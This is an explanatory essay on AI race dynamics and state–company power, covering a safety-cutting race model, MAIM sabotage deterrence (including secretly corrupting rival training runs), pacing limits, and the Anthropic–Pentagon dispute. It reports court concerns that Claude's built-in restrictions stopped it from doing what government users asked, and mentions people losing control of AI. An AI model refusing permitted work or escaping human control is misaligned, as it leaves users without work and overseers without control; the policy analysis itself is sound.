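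In a hypothetical race between two teams, each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. Each cares only about winning safely. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, meaning that a victory has a 90 percent chance of being safe, each wins half the time and has a 45 percent chance of a safe victory. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its chance of a safe victory rises to 47.6 percent (0.595 × 0.8). Its rival has the same reason to cut. Once both reach 0.5, neither can gain from further cuts, but each has only a 25 percent chance of a safe victory, and the world has a 50 percent chance of disaster.

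In the general case

s = range of skill / (number of teams × enmity)

up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is 1 if a team considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and 0 if it doesn't mind who wins. With five hostile teams s falls to 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises to 80 percent. With two teams whose enmity is 0.5, s is 1 and there is no disaster. A wider range of skill also helps, because cutting safety is then less likely to change who wins.

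Surprisingly, the average risk of disaster rises if the two hostile teams can see each other's skill. The weaker team can win only by cutting safety, and it loses nothing by cutting all of it. To stay ahead, the stronger team must then limit its safety to the size of its lead. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, the lead averages a third, so the average risk rises from 50 percent to 67 percent. Sharing data on capabilities could therefore make a race more dangerous unless the teams also agree on what to do with the data.

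The model is highly simplified, with one race, one prize, and safety work that only causes delay. Real companies have a commercial reason to be careful, because they lose customers when their systems misbehave. The model also assumes that a team always gains by winning. In "The Manhattan Trap" (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the beliefs that make states want to race should deter them. If superintelligence would bring total dominance, a state close to it may provoke a war and may lose control of the system. The rivals would then do better if both held back, and each would race only because it didn't trust the other to do so.

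Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view. They list three dangers for the United States: China could overtake it, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American policies designed to win a race could help push China into one.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival that fears the leader will gain a decisive advantage could try to stop the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No state would expect an aggressive bid for dominance through AI to succeed,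 because other states would sabotage it.

A rival state could start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack the power stations that supply its data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. To keep such a contest from turning into a general war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain in advance how they would escalate. They also want data centres far from cities and more openness about what each side is building.

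The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several places. A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but nobody has defined the point at which ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff and still couldn't say whether progress was 1.5 or 2.8 times its old rate. A foreign intelligence service would presumably know less, and might attack too late or for no reason.

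Sabotage also only delays the leader. If a cyberattack set the leader back by two months, its time horizon would be about a third shorter than without the attack, assuming it doubles every 3.6 months. To cancel a six-month lead, the attacker would have to cause six months of delay without provoking similar sabotage in return. Meanwhile, the leader could spread its work over more sites and keep backups.

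Rendall and colleagues write that they can hardly imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They cite a RAND working paper and a 2025 essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". They also consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly. So the threat of attack may fail to deter a rival in ordinary times but still lead to war in a crisis.

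### Agreeing to slow down

Leaders of two American companies have recently proposed limits on the pace of AI development. "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (The Next Web, November 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

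OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is ten, and a better model has a lower number. A limit on progress would therefore be a minimum perplexity. Calculating perplexity takes little computation and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions.

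Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could stop improving its model's text prediction and instead make it a better programmer through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Kaplan expects a limit on perplexity to push companies to do this.

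In the racing model, a limit that every company keeps removes the reward for cutting safety. But each company must be able to check that the others are keeping it, because one that secretly broke it could gain the lead the others gave up. An agreement among American companies would also not bind their Chinese competitors. If the Americans paused for five months and the Chinese did not, the present gap would roughly close.

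American competition law may also stand in the way, because it restricts agreements among competitors to hold back a product. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development ("Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown," Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

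The suit came two months before OpenAI's proposal, so it can't be about that proposal, but a formal pact on limits would give plaintiffs a clearer target than public statements do. In the US Chamber of Commerce's "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could tell companies which data they may share and which promises they may make to one another. It would not stop private parties from suing, so a cautious company might still prefer a limit imposed by the government.

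## Whether speed favours companies over states

OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI progress, and Anthropic replied within days. Congress would need months or years to pass a law on the same subject. Some writers conclude from such differences that AI is moving power from states to companies. Their argument has three premises:

1. Companies, not governments, build the most capable AI.
2. Companies decide faster than governments.
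3. AI changes faster than the law.

Power over how people use AI therefore moves to companies.

In "The AI Power Paradox" (Foreign Affairs, 2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argued that AI was developing too fast for the usual ways of making rules, and that the few companies controlling it held a kind of power that used to belong to states. They wanted governments to include these companies in negotiations over the rules.

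Legal scholars had long called the third premise the "pacing problem". Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. A legislature has to learn about a problem, draft a law and find a majority. Officials then write detailed rules, and companies may challenge them in court. If this takes three years and companies release a better model every four months, the rules will apply to models nine releases newer than the ones that prompted them. Acting early is also difficult. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that nobody knows what harm a technology will do while it is still easy to control, and that by the time they know, it has become hard to change.

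Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if whoever builds a technology also controls its use. Boeing builds bombers but doesn't choose their targets. The power to build a system differs from the power to withhold it from a customer, and both differ from the power to command, meaning to give orders about its use that others have to obey.

### Services, copies and models nobody has released

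States depend on companies for AI. Vinh Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that American security agencies run on AI infrastructure they don't own, didn't design and can't replicate.

How much power this gives a supplier depends on who runs the software. A supplier that runs it as a service can stop the service at once. If the customer has a copy on its own computers, the copy keeps working but gradually falls behind newer versions.

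SpaceX switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine in February 2022, about ten hours after a Ukrainian minister publicly asked for it. The Pentagon did not announce a contract for Starlink in Ukraine until June 2023. In September 2022, before that announcement, Ukraine wanted coverage near Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused to enable it, so a private citizen in effect decided whether an army could carry out an operation. Musk later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

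Musk's speed mattered less than Ukraine's lack of an alternative. A rough measure of a supplier's power is

Cost of a refusal = value of the product per month × months needed to replace it

No other company or state had a comparable satellite network, and building one would have taken years. An AI model is easier to replace because several companies sell similar ones.

Companies can also withhold a model by not releasing it. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees don't believe the strongest can be safely released. The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding models starts only at public release. Suppose a company keeps a model to itself for three months and the Pentagon fields it a month after release. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the Pentagon's model can handle tasks less than half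 as long as the company's newest model can. The company may have a good reason to wait, since an army shouldn't want a model that its makers can't control. But the government can't judge that reason unless the company tells it what the model can do.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest test of these powers began with two contract clauses. The account below relies mainly on the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

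American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded access to it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January Hegseth's AI strategy made "any lawful use" a required term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

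Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose and kill targets by itself, and that its engineers knew best how the model failed. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may lawfully buy location data from a broker, and software could combine millions of such records into a file on every citizen. For a company, the pacing problem means that a promise to obey the law offers little protection if the law is out of date. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

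The Pentagon replied that the law already sets the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, gave a more practical reason. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a meeting in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Nobody could make that call during an engagement that lasts seconds.

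If Parnell is right, the Pentagon didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, so the two sides were arguing mainly about who decides. But "human involvement" is vague, and a later administration might want what this one says it doesn't.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on the 27th. He threatened otherwise to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that the two threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any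 business with the company.

The bombing of Iran began the following day, while Claude was still supplying Maven's language functions. Trump had allowed up to six months to phase Claude out and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during that period. In early March Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the fighting. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

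By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael said in September that Maven had switched months earlier and that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The rest took longer than planned because so many systems contained Claude. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, about five weeks late, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

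### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin heard the case under a law that Congress first passed in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage. She blocked the ban and the designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no fair chance to respond. Anthropic lost only some claims against individual agencies and its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

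Lin also examined Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic had presented undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see what users ask. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from another company.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one on 25 September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's opinions. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government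 users asked. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

The two courts seem to disagree partly because they were discussing different dangers. Lin found that Anthropic has no remote switch. That does not resolve Katsas's concern, because a model's training determines what it refuses, with or without a switch. However, his concern applies to every supplier. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Tests before installation would reveal many refusals, whoever made the model. The record of refusals is also weaker than it sounds. In the one case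 Lin examined closely, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The Pentagon's best reason for leaving Anthropic was that the two couldn't agree on terms, and it didn't need a special label to leave on those grounds. Just Security distinguishes choosing another supplier, which is an operational judgement, from pressing third parties to avoid the company, which is a legal sanction. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The technology trade association CCIA worries in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what might make them a "risk".

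On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands, while Lin's ruling covers the designation under the older law, Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors.

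### Who was faster

The second premise, that companies decide faster than governments, does badly in this dispute.

| Who | Action | Time after the ban of 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Made its own deal with the Pentagon | Hours |
| District court | Blocked the ban temporarily | 27 days |
| District court | Ruled for Anthropic | 6 months |
| Appeals court | Ruled for the Pentagon | 7 months |
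| Pentagon | Stopped using Claude | Just over 7 months |

Legislatures and courts are slower than companies, but presidents and ministers can be as fast, at least when they only have to give an order. Trump and Hegseth acted three days after the meeting with Amodei, as fast as any company could have. Judges took weeks or months, and Congress was still debating bills on military AI. Presidents and ministers are also slow when they have to change thousands of computers.

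An official quoted by Vincent said that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. The official blamed restrictions on GenAI.mil, such as the lack of access to email and the inability to build agents. GenAI.mil's users have built many agents, so the official may have meant agents that can act in other programs. Either way, the government may be getting much less out of the models it rents than private users do.

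The third premise also needs a qualification, because companies don't always gain when technology changes faster than the law. Congress writes new laws slowly, but officials can apply old ones quickly, and an old law with broad wording can give the executive powers that the legislature never considered. Hegseth threatened or punished Anthropic with laws dating from 1950, 2010 and 2018, none of them written with today's AI in mind.

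### How states control companies

The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to give government orders priority. No court has decided whether the president could use it to make a company retrain a model. Even if that were allowed, the president would get an unwilling company's current model, but its researchers could resign before building the next one.

Excluding a company is easier. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 because contractors and other customers might also leave. But government lawyers noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Lin attributed the rise to her injunction, though it also suggests that a company with enough private customers can afford to refuse the Pentagon.

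States can also reward companies. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, puts the Pentagon's 2026 budget at $1 trillion. Governments can classify research, and the United States can forbid inventors to publish under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Governments can also deny companies chips, as the United States does to Chinese firms through export controls. Public authorities approve the sites and grid connections that data centres need, so even a company that trains a new model every few months depends on them for the electricity to run it.

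In June Trump tried to limit suppliers' power through NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security. Agencies must use their contracts to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system they rely on, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). As far as the law allows, officials must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen summarises the first rule as a ban on "kill switches" and on changes without the government's knowledge and approval.

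An agency can meet this rule by keeping its own copy of a model, fixing the version and testing each replacement before installing it. According to Lin's findings, Claude already worked this way. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault would have to wait for permission to repair it. The rule also protects only the models the government already has, and a model that stays the same for a year falls far behind. A company could therefore leave the government with an outdated model by declining to sell it the next one, without switching off the old one.

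A state can protect itself against a supplier's refusal by having more suppliers. Michael told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic, because the leading model changes every month. The Pentagon now has eight approved suppliers on its most secret networks, so it can turn to the others if one refuses. This wouldn't work if all eight refused the same request, but the deal OpenAI made within hours of Anthropic's ban suggests that competitors won't easily unite in refusing.

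Open models also limit how much a government loses when a company refuses to supply it. Even if every leading company refused, the government could download a model a few months behind the best. The American military would hesitate to do this, because most of the best open models are Chinese, but smaller states may have less choice.

### Companies and the state in China

China's example suggests that speed alone does not give companies power over states. Private firms there also build most of the leading models and release them quickly, but they have much less room to refuse the government. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and rules from 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many AI services to the public.

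Chinese officials have also acted fast against a rich company. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the payments firm Ant Group, publicly criticised financial regulators. Ten days later they stopped Ant's initial public offering, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to begin. If a Chinese AI company were punished for trying to restrict how the army used its model, a judge would probably not block the punishment within a month.

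The comparison suggests that courts, free speech and private customers are a better explanation than speed for Anthropic's ability to refuse. It doesn't show that the Chinese arrangement works better for the state. Beijing can order a company to cooperate, but an order can't make the company invent something or produce chips that the country's factories can't yet make. Investors' memories of cases like Ant's may also leave companies with less money for research.

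### Which power speed gives

Speed gives companies an advantage over states in building AI. A company that improves its models every few months stays ahead of any ministry that tries to build its own, and AI that helps with research could widen the gap.

Speed has mixed effects on a company's power to withhold its technology from a state. Rapid progress makes the next model more valuable, so the customer loses more if the company refuses to sell it. But rivals also progress quickly, which shortens the time a customer needs to replace a supplier. Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon some trouble and about seven months of work, and Claude was still available for most of that time. Musk's refusal stopped an operation because Ukraine had no other supplier. An AI company would gain the same kind of power if its lead grew until no substitute was good enough.

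Speed doesn't give companies the power to command. Anthropic could set terms for its own product, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from seeking the same uses from OpenAI. Its terms were also written promises that it had no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon could order its own staff to stop using Claude but couldn't make Anthropic change its mind.

Companies also share in command in a less visible way. A supplier's engineers decide how a targeting system ranks its options and which warnings it displays, and an officer with 36 seconds to decide will mostly choose from the options on the screen. The Brennan Center adds that industry leaders increasingly help shape policy on buying, testing and overseeing the technology they sell. This influence grows when officials are in a hurry, but they can regain it by testing the products themselves and taking longer to decide.

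### Who answers for the decision

The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. A democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Musk, and a country wouldn't want its weapons to depend on the conscience of whoever runs a company. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a supplier may refuse to sell something it considers unsafe, as an engineer may refuse to sign off a bridge. This reply is stronger for autonomous weapons, where the company knows how its model fails, than for surveillance, where the main question is what citizens should have to accept.

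Neither a company nor a defence ministry is the obvious body to answer that question. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, approves of how NSPM-11 makes commanders responsible for AI under a chain of command that runs from the public through the president, but he warns that this works only if the people in charge respect the other branches of government. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum replaced a Biden-era framework that prohibited some uses and required extra scrutiny of others.

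Congress is slow partly because it knows little about the military's use of AI. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon often doesn't even tell it which types of AI system the military is adopting or how well they work. Crowell & Moring report that on 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A legislator investigating a targeting system may therefore have to question a supplier that needs permission to answer from the department under investigation.

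Alexander Hamilton wanted a quick and energetic president, but he defended slowness in legislatures. He wrote in *Federalist No. 70* (1788) that their "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement encourages deliberation and restrains the majority. The Anthropic dispute offers some support for slowness. The 2010 law requires the defence secretary to consult officials, explain in writing why milder measures wouldn't do, and notify Congress. Hegseth announced the result first, and Michael's four-page justification is dated three days later. If they had followed the steps in order, someone might have asked why the Pentagon couldn't just change suppliers.

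But delay protects people only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. While Congress debates the limits on surveillance, agencies and companies settle them in contracts that the public may never see. Lin avoided this problem by blocking the ban after 27 days and then taking five months to decide. Congress could do something similar by prohibiting a use until it has voted, or by letting permission expire after a year unless it votes again. Its slowness would then hold the use back. Such a rule would suit domestic surveillance much better than missile defence, because a year's wait for surveillance rarely leads to deaths.
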